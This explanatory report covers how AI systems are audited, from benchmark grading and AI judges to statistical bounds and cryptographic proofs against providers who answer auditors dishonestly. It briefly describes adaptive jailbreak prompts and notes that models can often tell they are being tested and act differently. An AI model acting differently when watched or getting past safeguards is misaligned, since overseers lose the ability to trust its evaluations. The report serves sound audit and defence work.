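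Three suppliers wrote most of the 24,000 English prompts. Half are for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 prompts per category in each half. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. It released a tenth of the practice prompts openly and offered the rest on request, though it now describes all 12,000 as public. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few simple tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts the attack to the model's replies.

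The software sends each prompt once and records the response, and a group of AI models then judges whether the response breaks the rules. The score is the percentage of responses judged to break them. To convert the score into a grade, MLCommons mostly compares it with a reference score. The reference score is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. The last column of the table assumes a reference score of 2 per cent.

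| Grade | Rule for violating responses | With a reference score of 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 per cent | At most 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | Up to 1 per cent |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | Between 1 and 3 per cent |
| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times the reference | From 3 to under 6 per cent |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more | 6 per cent or more |

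A model with 1.2 per cent violating responses would be Good on this scale. If better small models later lowered the reference score to 0.5 per cent, the same, unchanged model would be only Fair. MLCommons intends the standard to rise in this way, so a certificate that states a grade also needs to give the date and the reference score.

The AI judges are designed to be strict and wrongly flag many harmless responses. Comparing a system with the reference models as a ratio cancels out much of this error, because the judges make the same kind of mistake with both. Some error remains, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

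No system had earned a grade of Excellent by the time of MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later test whose prompts try to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good under normal use, but every model tested performed less safely under such attacks. A grade from the ordinary test therefore can't replace a security test.

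China's security standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, and its forerunner, TC260-003, set fixed minimums for the size of the test question bank, the number of questions drawn from it and the pass rate. Providers know these thresholds in advance, and the thresholds don't change when competitors improve. But two providers with the same pass rate may have faced tests of very different difficulty, because a bank of easy questions can meet the size requirement as well as a bank of hard ones.

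### What reviewers see

The people who approve an AI system often cannot run these tests themselves. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a dashboard they built for such reviewers at the French bank BNP Paribas. A reviewer chooses a model, runs benchmarks based on COMPL-AI's requirements and sees a score for each requirement. The reviewer can click on a score to see the tests behind it and an example of the model's answers. The exported report identifies the run that produced the figures, so a later reader can trace them.

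VERA also adds the thresholds that COMPL-AI leaves out. It sorts scores into bands divided at 0.40 and 0.70, which Quériaux and colleagues describe as policy choices, not properties of the Act. Above the individual scores, a gauge shows a "Trust Factor" out of 100, which weights resistance to attacks at 35 per cent, toxicity at 25 per cent, and privacy and robustness at 20 per cent each.

In a trial with four small models, the Trust Factor ranged from 58.9 to 67.0, but 34.6 points of each score were the same for every model. All four got 1.000 for robustness because the software had fallen back on a simpler check, and 0.728 for privacy because that test scanned a set of artificial bank documents and did not involve the model. Quériaux and colleagues marked the fallback in the detailed view, but not on the gauge, after a reviewer at the bank mistook a fallback score for a real measurement.

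They also tested whether the dashboard helps people read results. Ten participants answered six factual questions from the raw result files and then six similar ones with the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 to 42 out of 60. The median time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, which the paper's abstract presents as a benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Part of the improvement may come from practice, since everyone used the raw files first, and from the dashboard's links, which led straight to the relevant view.

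Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, not the compliance staff the bank built the tool for. People did worse with the dashboard on one task. Only three correctly counted how many benchmarks had been run, compared with seven using the raw files. A reviewer needs that kind of information to notice what nobody tested. The study measured how well people find facts in a report, which may or may not lead to better decisions about releasing a model.

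### When the test misses the named property

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The film test is a doubtful measure of discrimination, and COMPL-AI has clearer failures. One of its benchmarks gives models harmful instructions, such as a request for steps to steal someone's identity, and rates how toxic the language of the response is. All twelve models scored between 0.98 and 1.00. But a polite guide to identity theft contains little toxic language, so it could score almost as well as a refusal.

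The privacy benchmark prompts the model with a person's name and checks whether it responds with that person's email address. Every model scored a perfect 1.00. The testers didn't know what was in most models' training data, so they used names and email addresses from one public dataset. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind are largely ineffective and make almost every model look perfect. The 1.00 still appears on a scorecard under "User Privacy Protection" and raises the average.

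To assess interpretability, COMPL-AI measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, partly by having it identify films from strings of emojis. This is useful to know, but it would not help a recruiter understand why the CV tool gave an applicant 64 points.

AILuminate has a similar problem with specialised advice. Under its guidelines, judges check whether a response about health, law, finance or elections contains a disclaimer, but do not assess its accuracy. A response with a dangerous medical error can therefore pass if it includes a disclaimer, and correct advice fails without one. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards they do not test. A hospital that saw only a good grade for "specialised advice" might well assume that the benchmark had tested the accuracy of medical advice.

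### AI judges

People cannot read 12,000 responses for every model, so many benchmarks use AI models as judges. Ghosh and colleagues found that errors by the judges were the largest source of uncertainty they had observed in AILuminate. MLCommons combines several judges to avoid relying on one developer's model, and has people check a sample of the verdicts.

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether language models are consistent when used as judges. Shergadwala works at Workday, which sells personnel software. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements about invented employees. Each model then judged 90 times whether each text followed its instructions, at the setting that minimises randomness. On average, the verdicts agreed more than 99 per cent of the time.

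The judges' reasons were much less stable. Shergadwala extracted the main point of each explanation, grouped those that meant nearly the same, and calculated what share of a judge's runs fell into the largest group. For the rule that a review may have at most 200 words, the share was 19 per cent. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. When the judges had to find specific items in the text, such as project examples, the share exceeded 90 per cent.

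Some of this instability is harmless. The share was 35 per cent for the question of whether a career statement was "action-oriented", but a judge could cite "lead" in one run and "transform" in another and be right both times. A word count has only one correct answer, so if the count changes between runs, at least one count is wrong. The verdict can still be correct if the text is well below the word limit, but near the limit the same mistakes could let through a text that breaks the rule.

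The study did not measure how often the verdicts were right, and a judge that always answered "yes" would also be perfectly stable. The models are now old, and newer ones may count better. Even so, an auditor who reruns an AI judge and gets the same verdict has shown only that the verdict is repeatable. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything a program can check exactly, such as word counts and file formats, and AI judges only for matters such as tone. The auditor should also have people assess a sample of the same responses and report how often the judge disagreed with them, separately for passes and failures.

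### Controls that exist only on paper, or only in code

An auditor can also search a system's code for a required control without running it. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study by the compliance-software firm Vanta, shows how such static checks go wrong. Three Claude models wrote software for four tasks, such as a login service and a database set-up. They did each task twice, once from a neutral request and once with an added sentence mentioning SOC 2, a framework for auditing how service companies protect data. Although the study examined code written by AI rather than the behaviour of an AI system, an auditor uses the same method when searching the CV tool's code for a logging function.

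The researchers derived 12 to 15 yes-or-no items for each task from the SOC 2 criteria. The programs met 47 to 88 per cent of the items with the neutral request and 86 to 100 per cent with the added sentence. Nobody ran the programs during scoring, so an item counted as met if the code for it was there. The researchers say that even a score of 100 per cent would not mean the software would pass an audit, since SOC 2 prescribes no technical measures and they chose the items themselves.

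The researchers first scored the code with an automated search for text patterns. For the sixteen programs written by the two older models, the search disagreed on 27 of 216 judgements with an AI grader that considered what the code meant. The search was stricter in 21 of these cases, often because it misread good code. For instance, it flagged a rule that blocked open network access because the rule contained the forbidden address.

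The pattern search also missed a real defect in a program by the newest model. Deleting a database outside the main production system would discard its data without a final backup. The search looked for the setting written out as "true", but the program calculated the value from another setting. Errors also arise when the control lies outside the code. Amazon has encrypted new storage by default since 2023, so a program without an encryption command can still store its files encrypted.

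The most serious error came from the checklist. The researchers first checked sixteen programs for four dangerous faults, such as publicly readable storage, and found none. After adding five more faults to the list, they checked the same files again and found a debugging tool that let outsiders run commands on the server, and two programs that let anyone download other users' documents without logging in. One of those programs also exposed every stored name and email address. A clean result from a static check applies only to the faults on the list, so an auditor should publish the list with the result.

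### Why shared tests remain useful, and what hiding them achieves

Ghosh and colleagues argue that shared tests give developers, buyers and policymakers a common procedure and a way to track progress. If each provider wrote its own questions, a buyer could not compare providers. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models benchmarked with the AILuminate family of tests.

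A crude test can also expose a serious failure. The AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and COMPL-AI checks this with 74 yes-or-no questions that the model must answer by saying it is not human. Yi-34B got only 36 per cent right, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 59 per cent. Despite the benchmark's weaknesses, a company that wanted to use either model for customer service would have had a problem to fix. A perfect score would be much weaker evidence of compliance, because a user could ask in other words or in the middle of a long conversation. In most of the tests described here, a low score likewise often justifies a firmer conclusion than a high one.

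High scores are even weaker evidence if the model saw the questions during training (contamination). COMPL-AI relies on public benchmarks, which can end up in training data unintentionally. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student who has seen the exam paper. The announcement does not estimate how much contamination raises scores, which will vary by benchmark and model. A scorecard based on public questions should at least state when they were published and when the model's training data ended.

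Secret prompts reduce this risk but don't remove it. To test a model that runs on the provider's servers, the tester normally has to send the prompts there and rely on the provider's promise not to keep them. Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google, describe a pilot from August 2026 that addresses this weakness. A version of the company's Gemini Flash Lite model ran in a protected computing environment where Google could not see the prompts and the testers could not see the model's weights. Proving that a test was run as claimed is a further problem, and this is the company's own account of a single model.

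Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can find the flaws in COMPL-AI's film test because its method is public. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret. It also withholds which AI judges it uses and how it combines their verdicts, since a developer could otherwise build the judges into a product as a filter and get a perfect score. Outsiders then have to trust MLCommons on the points where benchmarks most often fail. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few independent reviewers inspect the hidden material under a confidentiality agreement and publish their opinion of it.

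Hiding the official prompts does not stop a developer from training for the test, because MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool. Training a model on the practice prompts may therefore raise its official score without making it safer when people ask in a different style. MLCommons holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test to check for this, but they will reveal little if they closely resemble the old ones.

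Replacing prompts regularly makes leaks less damaging but complicates comparisons over time, since a lower score may only mean that the new prompts are harder. The tester can check this by running several models on both the old and the new set. AILuminate's relative grades also help, provided MLCommons reruns the reference models on the new prompts. Even with new prompts, models can often tell that they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use.

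Any fixed list of prompts is a poor guide to how well a system resists deliberate attacks. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by the testing company PRISM Eval, whose software rewrites a prompt after each attempt. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on another, so a fair test of resistance may have to use different prompts for each model, which makes the results harder to compare. The tester should report how many attempts the software was allowed as well as how many succeeded.

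## What a finite test can prove: mathematical results

A test covers only some of the cases a system will handle. An auditor can use statistics to put an upper bound on how often the system fails in the remaining cases, as long as they test the same system that users get. If the provider gives the auditor different answers than it gives users, the guarantees are much weaker and the auditor needs other safeguards.

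### What a clean run rules out

Suppose the provider is honest, and the CV tool reads 500 test CVs without a mistake. If the tool misreads a share *p* of all CVs and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* correct readings in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, fewer than one audit in a hundred would show no mistakes in 500 CVs, so the auditor can rule that rate out. If it were 0.1 per cent, 61 per cent of audits would show no mistakes, so that rate remains plausible.

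By convention, auditors rule out every failure rate that would make the chance of a clean run less than 5 per cent. The highest remaining rate, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Clean tests | Highest error rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Errors in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | 26,000 |
| 100 | 3 per cent | 3,000 |
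| 500 | 0.6 per cent | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but to show that it is below 0.01 per cent, a provider needs about 30,000 tests with no errors. If the auditor allows one error, showing a rate below 0.6 per cent takes about 790 tests instead of the 500 needed with no errors, and the auditor must settle on that plan before seeing the results.

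Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence would be very unlikely under it. If a tool passes 500 tests without a failure, the auditor can reject the presumption that it fails 0.6 per cent of the time or more. An auditor who starts by presuming that the tool complies can never confirm that presumption this way. Ten tests without a failure would give no reason to reject it, but they are also compatible with an error rate of 26 per cent. Cen and Alur therefore object to calls for a "statistically significant" audit that don't name the presumption, because a significant result can only be evidence against a presumption.

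The limit also holds only for the kind of cases the auditor sampled. Suppose 2 per cent of applicants upload scanned CVs, which the tool always misreads, and the 500 test CVs are all typed. The tool passes every test and the calculated limit is 0.6 per cent, but in use it fails on 2 per cent of applicants. If the auditor had drawn the 500 CVs at random from real applications, the chance of including no scanned ones would have been about 1 in 24,000.

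The limit also depends on whether the tests are independent. If someone produces 500 test CVs by making ten small variations of each of 50 originals, and the variations of each original always pass or fail together, the auditor effectively has 50 tests and the limit is 5.8 per cent.

Measuring a gap between groups takes even more data. The CV tool's measured gap was 3 points, with a margin of error of about 4, and the agreed limit was 5. To shrink the margin to 2 points, the auditor would need about 4,500 men and 4,500 women. At 1,000 of each a year, the bank would take more than four years to reach that number, and by then the provider would probably have replaced the tool.

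### Many checks at once

A compliant system can fail a check by chance. If a scorecard has 18 independent checks and each wrongly fails a compliant system 5 per cent of the time, the system has a 60 per cent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95^18). The chance is lower if wrongful failures tend to occur together.

The auditor can make each check less sensitive, lowering its false-alarm rate to about 0.28 per cent. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm across all the checks just under 5 per cent, but the auditor then needs more tests to catch a real fault.

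If the auditor instead presumes non-compliance and requires convincing evidence on every check, a system that violates one requirement has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that check, and so at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. But a good system would often fail too. With a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 18 independent checks, it would pass them all only 15 per cent of the time.

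Repeated audits create a similar risk. If a non-compliant system has a 5 per cent chance of passing an audit, a provider that commissions 14 fresh audits has a 51 per cent chance of passing at least once. The certificate should therefore state how many audits came before it, including any that the provider abandoned.

Cen and Alur warn that reusing the same data invalidates the basic guarantees. After a fix, a clean second run on the same 500 CVs does not support the 0.6 per cent limit. The auditor would need a clean run on 500 new CVs.

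### Right once and right every time

On most benchmarks, a model answers each question once, or a question counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures whether models get easy questions right every time. It has 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. In one public prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

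The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a strict measure, under which a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on that measure, with scores ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five could solve every family when given several chances, so they had the ability but did not apply it consistently.

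Small error rates add up quickly over a task with many steps. If a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will more likely than not have made a mistake by step 23. But real errors tend to cluster on particular questions. In this benchmark, visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a text-only application might be more accurate than the benchmark average.

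Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that were hard for models, keeping a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 86 per cent figure therefore does not estimate consistency on everyday questions, but it does show how much a single-try score can miss. If the CV tool gives varying answers, the auditor should run each CV several times and report how often the decision changes.

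Variants in the same family are not independent, so Kelly and colleagues resample whole families when they calculate margins of error. With only 136 families, even a model that passed all of them could still fail up to 2.2 per cent of similar families.

### If the auditor gets special answers

None of these calculations holds if the provider recognises the auditor's questions and answers them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts in its public advertising library, ran them repeatedly and deleted what came up. The regulators' searches then made the service look better than it did to its users.

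Godinot and colleagues calculate the smallest change a provider would have to make to pass a fairness test. The system passes if the absolute value of its demographic parity gap *d* (the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions) is at most a tolerance *ε*.

In a balanced audit set of 400, each group has 200 people, so one changed answer shifts that group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, and two can hide a gap of 0.01. To bring a true gap *d* within the limit *ε*, the provider must change at least (|*d*| − *ε*) × *n*min answers, where *n*min is the size of the smaller group. If the CV tool had a true gap of 8 points and the limit were 5, the provider would have to change at least 30 of the 2,000 answers. Concealment takes fewer changes when one group is small, because each answer moves that group's rate further.

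The auditor can include some cases whose true answers it already knows, for example because it sent them through the interface that ordinary users see. Godinot and colleagues call these cases canaries. Suppose the provider changes *m* of *n* answers, and each canary has a probability *q* of going unrecognised. The chance that the provider changes a particular canary's answer is then *qm*/*n*. With *k* canaries, the chance of catching at least one change is:

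1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

The table applies this formula to a balanced audit set of 400, with *q* = 0.8.

| Gap hidden | Answers changed | Detected with 5 canaries | With 20 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 18% | 56% | 87% |

Canaries work reasonably well against large deceptions but are weak against a provider whose system is only slightly over the limit, and such a provider may be the most tempted to cheat. The calculation also assumes that an honest system always gives the same answer to the same query. If the tool's answers vary, or the provider updates it between the two queries, a mismatch needs investigation before anyone calls it deception.

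### Why better questions may not help

A more sophisticated auditor might choose each question based on the earlier answers. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues examined how much this helps if the provider can replace its model after the audit. They assume the new model must repeat the old answers on the audited cases, because the auditor could ask about those again. All other answers may change.

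They proved that if the provider's models can produce any possible pattern of answers, no black-box strategy does better than random sampling with the right number of people from each group. Under this assumption, an answer about one applicant gives no information about another, so only the number of people audited in each group matters, not which people.

The theorem also gives the exact uncertainty that remains after an audit. Before any audit, the gap can be anywhere from −1 (every woman shortlisted and no man) to +1 (the reverse), a range of 2. The audit reduces that range by the audited share of each group. If the auditor checks 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the remaining range is 2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6. Random sampling is the best available strategy here, but it still protects poorly against a later switch.

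Few real models can produce every possible pattern. Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that can memorise any answers on a limited number of cases and stay accurate elsewhere. Large models can often do this. They then tested linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, using a tenth of the data as the audit set. On the two larger datasets, with 6,172 and 22,268 people, the linear models and simple networks left the provider very little room to change the gap. On the smallest, with 395 students, even simple models could fit almost anything. The flexible tree models allowed changes close to the theoretical maximum of 2 on the smallest and largest datasets, but not on the one with 6,172 people.

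An auditor who knows that the CV tool is a simple linear model can therefore learn more from 200 answers than one who doesn't know the type of model. The second auditor has to allow for every pattern, so the theorem still applies. This is a good argument for giving auditors at least some information about the model in addition to black-box access.

### How far the gap can grow after a pass

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated a minimum for the damage that a provider could do after certification. Like Godinot and colleagues, they let the provider change every answer that the auditor did not check. They proved that the gap can grow by at least:

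(*N* − *B*)/*s*max

*B* is the number of audited cases, and *s*max is the size of the larger group. *N* is the number of people whose outcomes the provider could reverse to widen the gap. These are the rejected members of the group it favours and the accepted members of the other group.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the tool shortlists 500 of each, so the gap is zero. A provider that wanted to favour men could accept the 500 rejected men and reject the 500 accepted women, so *N* = 1,000. If the auditor checks 400 of these cases, the gap can still grow by (1,000 − 400)/1,000 = 0.6. For example, if the 400 are split evenly between the rejected men and the accepted women, the provider can reverse its decisions on the other 300 in each group and shortlist 800 men and 200 women.

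Even this assumes that the auditor guessed correctly which group the provider would favour. If the auditor checked the same 400 cases, a provider that favoured women instead could shortlist every woman and no men, for a gap of 1.0. The two extremes span 1.6, exactly the range the 2024 theorem gives.

An audit set designed to limit later changes can misrepresent the current system. The 200 rejected men and 200 accepted women would suggest a gap of 100 percentage points in a tool that has none. Verma and colleagues therefore also considered audit sets that have equal numbers from each group and estimate the true gap to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the gap in the example could still grow by at least 79 points. The auditor has to choose between measuring the current system accurately and restricting what the provider can do later.

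These figures rest on the assumption that the provider can choose any answers for the unaudited cases. Verma and colleagues tested more realistic providers on datasets about students, German borrowers and US criminal defendants (COMPAS). They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on all three datasets, and also a small neural network on the student data. For each audit set, they searched for the most biased model of the same type that still gave the same answers on the audited cases.

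The increases were consistently smaller than the theoretical minimum for an unrestricted provider. On COMPAS, the gap could grow very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases. Logistic regression applies the same weights to everyone, so holding a few dozen answers constant also restricts most of the others. Larger audit sets reduced the increases further but did not eliminate them.

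For ordinary products, an increase of 0.6 is an unlikely worst case. A provider also wants its tool to be useful, and the bank would probably notice if the share of women on its shortlists collapsed. But the reassuring results apply only if the deployed system is the simple model, with no other software altering its answers. A black-box auditor can't verify that, so a certificate based on 400 answers can't rule out a large change later. The auditor would also need something like a cryptographic seal on the model or regular checks after deployment.

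### Comparing the answers with outside data

One defence is to collect reference data from a source the provider does not control. The auditor of the CV tool could ask experienced recruiters to judge a set of CVs and count how often the tool disagrees with them. If it disagrees much more often than a competent tool should, the provider may have altered the answers.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reference data must stay private. A provider that knows what the auditor expects can always present a fair set of answers that meets those expectations, if one exists. The method also fails if the reference judgements show no gap, because making answers look fairer then doesn't move them away from the reference.

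In their experiments on census records and celebrity photographs, a provider could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, often the system's entire gap. Even without manipulation, the models disagreed with the reference labels in roughly 10 to 20 per cent of cases, which made altered answers harder to detect. If an unmanipulated CV tool disagreed with the recruiters on 300 of 2,000 applicants, 30 altered answers would be hard to notice.

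Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then increased the audit set from 100 to up to 5,000 cases. When the task was judging whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the amount of unfairness the provider could hide fell to zero. Good models largely agree on smiles, so the auditor could set a strict limit on disagreements. In the other three experiments, some unfairness stayed hidden however much data the auditor used. Hiring is probably closer to those three, since competent recruiters often disagree about candidates.

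The auditor can also compare the interface the provider set up for the audit with the one ordinary users see. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) show in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that this second source is necessary, because an auditor with only the audit interface cannot distinguish altered answers that meet the fairness limit from those of a fair system. The two sources need not match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the provider were honest.

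They tested this in a simulation with census data on income. The users' system was strongly biased against women, while the audit interface changed just enough of the women's unfavourable decisions to favourable ones to pass the audit. The user interface did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2 per cent of the time. With 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70 per cent chance of detecting the deception.

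The paper reports that about 340 cross-checks make detection certain, but it describes that allocation as 90 per cent of the budget, when 340 is only 45 per cent of 750. Either way, using more queries for cross-checking leaves fewer for measuring the gap, so making certain of honesty means measuring fairness less precisely.

The auditor must not rely on the provider for the figure for how often the two sources normally disagree, and should estimate it from a census or another independent source. If the provider could persuade the auditor that many mismatches are innocent, it could pass off its alterations as normal disagreement. The comparison also fails if the provider can recognise the auditor on the user interface, so the auditor has to look like an ordinary user there.

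### Hiding the audit set

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues describes a protocol, R²esPIR, that keeps the provider from learning which answers count. For the CV tool, it would work like this:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 CVs that represent the bank's applicants.
2. The provider runs the tool on all 2,000 and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which fixes the answers without revealing them.
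3. The auditor secretly picks 400 CVs at random and retrieves only their answers, using encrypted requests.
4. The auditor decrypts the answers and calculates the gap.

The encrypted requests use private information retrieval. Each request is essentially an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the answer the auditor wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider's server multiplies this list with its table of answers without decrypting it, and returns a result that only the auditor can read. This hides the auditor's choice of CVs from the provider, and the auditor learns no more about the tool than in an ordinary audit of 400 cases.

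A provider that wants to cheat now has to alter answers across the whole candidate set. In a balanced set of 2,000, lowering the gap by 0.01 takes 10 changed answers instead of 2. The provider also needs a safety margin, because the auditor's random sample of 400 may show a larger gap than the full set.

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three real datasets and used their formulas to calculate how often an auditor would catch a provider that hides half of its gap. The table shows the results with 50 canaries.

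| Dataset and groups compared | Original gap | Detected in an ordinary audit | Detected with a hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card clients, gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (hate speech on Twitter), language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is real but depends on how cautious the provider is. For COMPAS and race, the provider changes 39 of 1,389 answers in the ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 with the hidden set. Those 156 changes remove the entire gap, which the calculation assumes the provider does to be safe. If it removed only half the gap, it would change about 78 of 2,778 answers, the same 2.8 per cent as in the ordinary audit. A canary would then be no more likely to expose it, but it would fail the fairness test about half the time. With the hidden set, a dishonest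 provider must therefore accept a higher risk of either failing or being exposed.

Neither method works well on HateDay. The gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8 per cent of the data, so a few changes are enough. Godinot and colleagues recommend large candidate sets with a reasonable number of people from each group, and audit sets without severe imbalance.

The encrypted retrieval takes little time and data. With a 128-kibibyte table of answers, which could hold about a million yes-or-no decisions at one bit each, a request took about 1 millisecond and used 8 kibibytes. At that speed, 400 requests would take less than half a second. A request took 0.12 seconds and used 855 kibibytes with a 1-gibibyte table, and took 3.6 seconds and used 2.4 mebibytes with an 8-gibibyte table.

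These measurements exclude preparation, including the time the provider needs to run its system on every candidate. For a CV tool this takes little time, but for a slow system it could take longer than any other step. The auditor could avoid a shared candidate set if the provider's model could process encrypted inputs, but that usually requires far more computing power and often requires changes to the model.

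The provider still sees the whole candidate set and can adjust its answers for all of it. If the set leaves out scanned CVs or part-time applicants, a pass gives no assurance about them. The digest prevents the provider from changing its answers during the audit, but it doesn't show that the bank's applicants get the same answers. To check that, the auditor needs canaries or another source that the provider doesn't control.

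## Cryptographic and hardware proofs that an audit was run as claimed

Suppose the auditor of the CV tool reports a 3-point gap, and the provider advertises the result as "verifiable". That word can cover three separate claims:

- **The score came from this model and this test.** Version 3, run on these 2,000 CVs, really produced the 3-point gap.
- **The deployed model is the tested one.** Version 3 also scores the bank's applicants.
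- **The deployed model behaves well on new cases.** Next year's applicants will see a similar gap.

An audit can establish the first claim without establishing the other two.

### Seals, proofs and protected processors

To make a cryptographic commitment to a model, the provider combines the model with a random number, computes a short string from the two, and publishes the string. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a commitment has to be hiding (nobody can learn anything about the model from the string) and binding (the provider can't later produce a different model that matches the string). The string doesn't show how good the model is, but it fixes which model later evidence refers to.

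A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the CV tool, the statement could be: "The model behind this commitment, run on these 2,000 CVs, shortlists 400 men and 370 women." The commitment, the CVs and the counts are public, while the model's weights stay secret. The provider's software rewrites the model's calculations as a list of additions and multiplications, called a circuit, then generates a proof that the provider holds weights that match the commitment and produce these counts. If the statement is false, the provider has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the auditor's software accepts.

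A trusted execution environment, or enclave, relies on hardware instead. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the cloud company running the machine can't read it. The chip also computes a fingerprint (a hash) of the software it loads, and signs a statement containing that fingerprint with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for anyone who receives the statement. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the fingerprint must match software the recipient has approved, and the statement must contain a random number the recipient has just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old one.

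A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it stands for. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends software that anyone can rebuild from public source code with an identical result. If the provider has swapped in other software, a single honest person can expose the swap by rebuilding the public code and publishing the mismatch.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What stays open |
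|---|---|---|
| The score came from this model and this test | A zero-knowledge proof about a committed model, or a signed enclave run | Whether the test was a good one; which model users get |
| The deployed model is the tested one | A proof or enclave signature with each answer, tied to the audited model | Software and people around the model |
| The deployed model behaves well on new cases | All of the above, plus fresh test data drawn after the commitment | Kinds of cases the auditor did not sample |

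### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for auditing a model when the provider won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its test. Neither the provider nor the auditor has to trust the other or the cloud company.

1. **Prepare.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the provider can have it shrunk by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation). The enclave does this itself and signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the full and shrunken versions.
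2. **Audit.** A new enclave starts up and publishes an encryption key, with a signed statement that the key belongs to approved software. The provider checks the statement and uploads the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with the test code and data, which the regulator has agreed to beforehand. The enclave runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test code can tamper with the rest, and calculates one overall result.
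3. **Publish.** The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, sends it to a public log and shuts down.
4. **Serve users.** Another enclave fetches the statements from the log and stops if the provider loads a model with a different fingerprint. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can prove to a regulator that the audited model gave it.

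Without the last step, the log shows only that the provider once had a model with this score.

The design also lets a provider serve the full model when only the shrunken version has been audited. The signature proves that the shrunken version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the published pseudocode, the audit signature covers the fingerprints of the model and the test but omits the score, although the signature described in the text includes it. This is probably a slip, but an engineer who copied the pseudocode literally would leave the score open to alteration.

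Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reduced to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The 4-bit model answered 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for a 16-bit version on a graphics processor. They attributed the gap to precision and to how much text the model could take in. The toxicity rates were almost the same (2.4 and 2.6 per cent).

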